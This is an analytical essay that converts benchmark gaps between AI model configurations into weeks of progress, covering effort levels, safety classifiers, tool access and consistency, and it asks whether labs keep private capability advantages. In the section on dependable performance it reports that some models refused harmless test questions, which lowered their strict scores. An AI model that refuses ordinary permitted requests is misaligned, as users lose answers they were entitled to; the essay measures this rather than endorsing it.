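The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many tests into a single scale, so it depends less on how fast scores rise on any one of them. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each test. It looks for the values that best reproduce the real scores with this formula:

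expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, adding five points of capability raises the expected score to 73%, and further steps of five raise it to 88%, 95% and 98%. The first step adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds only three.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

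The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. The estimate comes from a straight line through 13 record-setting models, using data from 1 September 2026. For models that don't reason, Epoch AI found a rate of six points a year.

That line follows the strongest configuration anyone has tested, not the one most people use. For each model and test, Epoch AI takes the highest score across effort settings and hosting companies. A model's ECI can therefore combine a medium-effort score on one test with a max-effort score on another, even if no single setting scores that well on both.

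Five of the 13 record-setters are Pro versions from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 Pro has an ECI of 161.7, GPT-5.5 has 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Instant, which free ChatGPT users had in June, has 143.6. On the trend of 14 points a year, GPT-5.5 was less than three months behind the Pro version, and Instant was almost 16 months behind. Some of this lag may come from different weights, so it doesn't measure the within-model gap.

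An older version of the index scored some models separately at different settings, which gives a cleaner comparison. The table converts data from Epoch AI at 14 points a year.

| Model | Lower setting | ECI | Higher setting | ECI | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No reasoning | 138.1 | 32,000 reasoning tokens | 142.5 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No reasoning | 136.2 | 64,000 reasoning tokens | 139.2 | 2.6 |
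| Grok-3 mini | Low | 137.5 | High | 140.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium | 142.0 | High | 144.1 | 1.8 |
| o3 | Medium | 144.1 | High | 144.3 | 0.1 |

Epoch AI didn't always have results from the same tests for both settings, so a difference of a point or less means little. The models are from 2025. Still, even switching reasoning off completely set these two Claude models back by less than four months.

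### Three gaps in weeks of progress

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the classifiers cost Fable 5.1 5.1 points. The unrestricted model had improved from 45% with Mythos 5 on 9 June to 60.9% with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, a gain of 15.9 points in 12 weeks. Dividing the gap by the weekly gain gives

5.1 ÷ (15.9 ÷ 12) = 3.8 weeks

The classifiers therefore set Fable users back by about four weeks on this test. The table applies the same method to an effort gap and a tool gap, using scores from Anthropic. BenchCAD scores run from 0 to 1.

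| What the user lacks | Test | Gap | Gain in 12 weeks | Equivalent | How to close it |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Freedom from classifiers | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 points | 15.9 points | 4 weeks | Get vetted access |
| Max effort instead of medium | CursorBench | 5.4 points | 2.9 points | 22 weeks | Pay more per task |
| Tools for running code and cropping images | BenchCAD | 0.406 | 0.168 | 29 weeks | Connect the tools |

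The classifier result assumes that progress was steady between the two releases and that Anthropic's progress was typical of the leading companies. It also counts a point near 45% the same as a point near 60%, but this makes little difference here, since Epoch AI's curve gives a similar figure of 3.9 weeks. Chance matters more, because each score has a standard error of up to two points. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly eight weeks.

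Progress may also have been slower than usual. Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. At 14 points a year, that gain would take about nine weeks instead of 12, which would shorten the classifier gap to three weeks. The margins of error on the two scores overlap heavily, so this is only a rough check.

The effort gap is almost the same size in points as the classifier gap but nearly six times as long in weeks, because CursorBench scores rose slowly. The 22-week estimate is probably too high, because it ignores that Fable 5.1 also did the work for a little over half of Fable 5's cost. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored seven points below its best score, and Fable 5.2 beat that best score by 15 points ten weeks later. At that rate, the medium-effort gap is about five weeks, although Fable 5.2 cost more than twice as much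 per task.

The method works worst for tools. On Chartography, the chart-reading test, Fable 5.1 scores 43.6 points lower without tools. Fable's score with tools rose by only two points in the 12 weeks, and at that rate the gap would equal five years of progress. Fable's score without tools rose by six points, which would make the gap 20 months. Neither figure helps much if a developer could connect the tools in an afternoon.

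In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to any scale of this kind. Lewis argues that percentages, the ECI and time horizons can usually rank models, but that equal steps on them don't represent equal improvements in ability. The ECI's even spacing depends on Epoch AI's assumption that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently.

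Rankings alone can still put limits on a gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, below Fable 5.1. If that ranking isn't due to chance, Fable 5.1 with its classifiers was less than six weeks behind the best Claude model on sale. On CursorBench, Fable 5 at max effort scored 70.5% in June, more than Fable 5.1 scored at medium effort in September. People who used medium effort for this kind of work were therefore at least 12 weeks behind. Neither limit depends on equal steps, so both are more reliable than the figures in the table.

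### Why the gaps don't add up

Suppose a model scores 60% at high effort and 50% at medium. Suppose also that a classifier sends a fifth of the tasks to a weaker model, which scores 40% on them whatever effort the user selects.

| Effort | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| High | 60% | 56% |
| Medium | 50% | 48% |

Lower effort alone reduces the score by ten points and the classifier alone by four, but together they reduce it by 12 instead of 14, because the effort setting makes no difference on tasks that the weaker model handles. In other cases, two limits can make each other worse. Extra effort improves BenchCAD results most when the model has tools to check its work, so choosing low effort reduces the score more once a user connects the tools.

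The average loss can be small even when the loss in one subject is severe. Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback at launch, has an ECI 4.75 points lower than Fable 5's, equal to about four months. If 5% of sessions fell back to it, the average loss would be about six days. A security researcher whose sessions all fell back would lose the full four months.

Even four months understates the loss for some security work, because the ECI measures general ability. On the Firefox exploit test, Opus 4.8 was 89 points behind Mythos 5.1. Averaging that test with 19 others on which the classifiers made no difference would reduce the gap to 4.5 points, less than the medium-effort gap on CursorBench. Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index would suit this comparison better.

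### Best scores and dependable performance

A model's best score can overstate what anyone, including the developer's own staff, can rely on it to do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. People were right 91% of the time in a trial of one version of each question.

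The researchers, who all work at Google, grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants. Under their strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have passed only 70% of the families (0.978^16). It passed more because most of its errors fell on a few questions.

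Higher effort mainly made the models more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35% of the families at low effort and 68% at max, and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63% at low and 81% at high, but GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points at low effort. If one right answer in 16 had been enough to pass, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored close to 100% at every setting, so a company that reports the best of many attempts can miss much of the consistency that low-effort users lose.

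Refusals also matter more when a user needs consistent answers. Only Anthropic's models refused any of these harmless questions. Fable 5.1 refused 1.9% of tries, which lowered its strict score by 4.5 points because a whole family counts as failed if it contains one refusal. Fable 5.2 refused 0.6% and lost 2.5 points.

Models fail less often in everyday use than on these questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one model made a mistake in their trials. The drop from 96–98% to 86% is also not a within-model gap. The models were already running at high effort or above, so neither users nor the developer can avoid most of the drop by changing a setting.

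### Can customers buy nearly everything?

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that its public model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in more than 95% of sessions. The converted figures support this for ordinary work, where the classifiers set the public model back by a few weeks of progress at most. API customers can also close the effort gap by paying about 2.4 times the low-effort price with Fable 5.1, or 4.4 times with Astra. But Anthropic was comparing two products, so its claim doesn't cover what its staff could do with more computation than any product allows.

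Toby Ord argues that this private advantage could be very large because a company could use up to a million times the normal computation on its most important work. The blogger at Grey Enlightenment similarly argues that no one could have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200 subscription.

Above medium effort, Astra gained about three points on the Intelligence Index each time its output doubled. As a rough estimate, a hundredfold increase in output, or 6.6 doublings, would add about 20 points if that rate continued. The best score on the index rose by eight points between early September and early November. At that pace, a 20-point gain would take about five months. A five-month lead would be large when companies release new models every two or three months.

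The real advantage is probably smaller, because that rate can't continue. If it did, Ord's millionfold increase would take Astra's score above the maximum of 100. The benefit also depends on the task. In Humanity's First Exam, switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its score by 42 points on maths and algorithms but only three on vision. An outside company could also buy part of the advantage by paying about $620 per task, a hundred times Astra's cost at max effort, for repeated attempts.

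The case for a large private advantage is much stronger for safeguards, because ordinary customers can't close that gap at any price. But vetted customers can get much of the same ability in their own field, so even this advantage isn't completely private.
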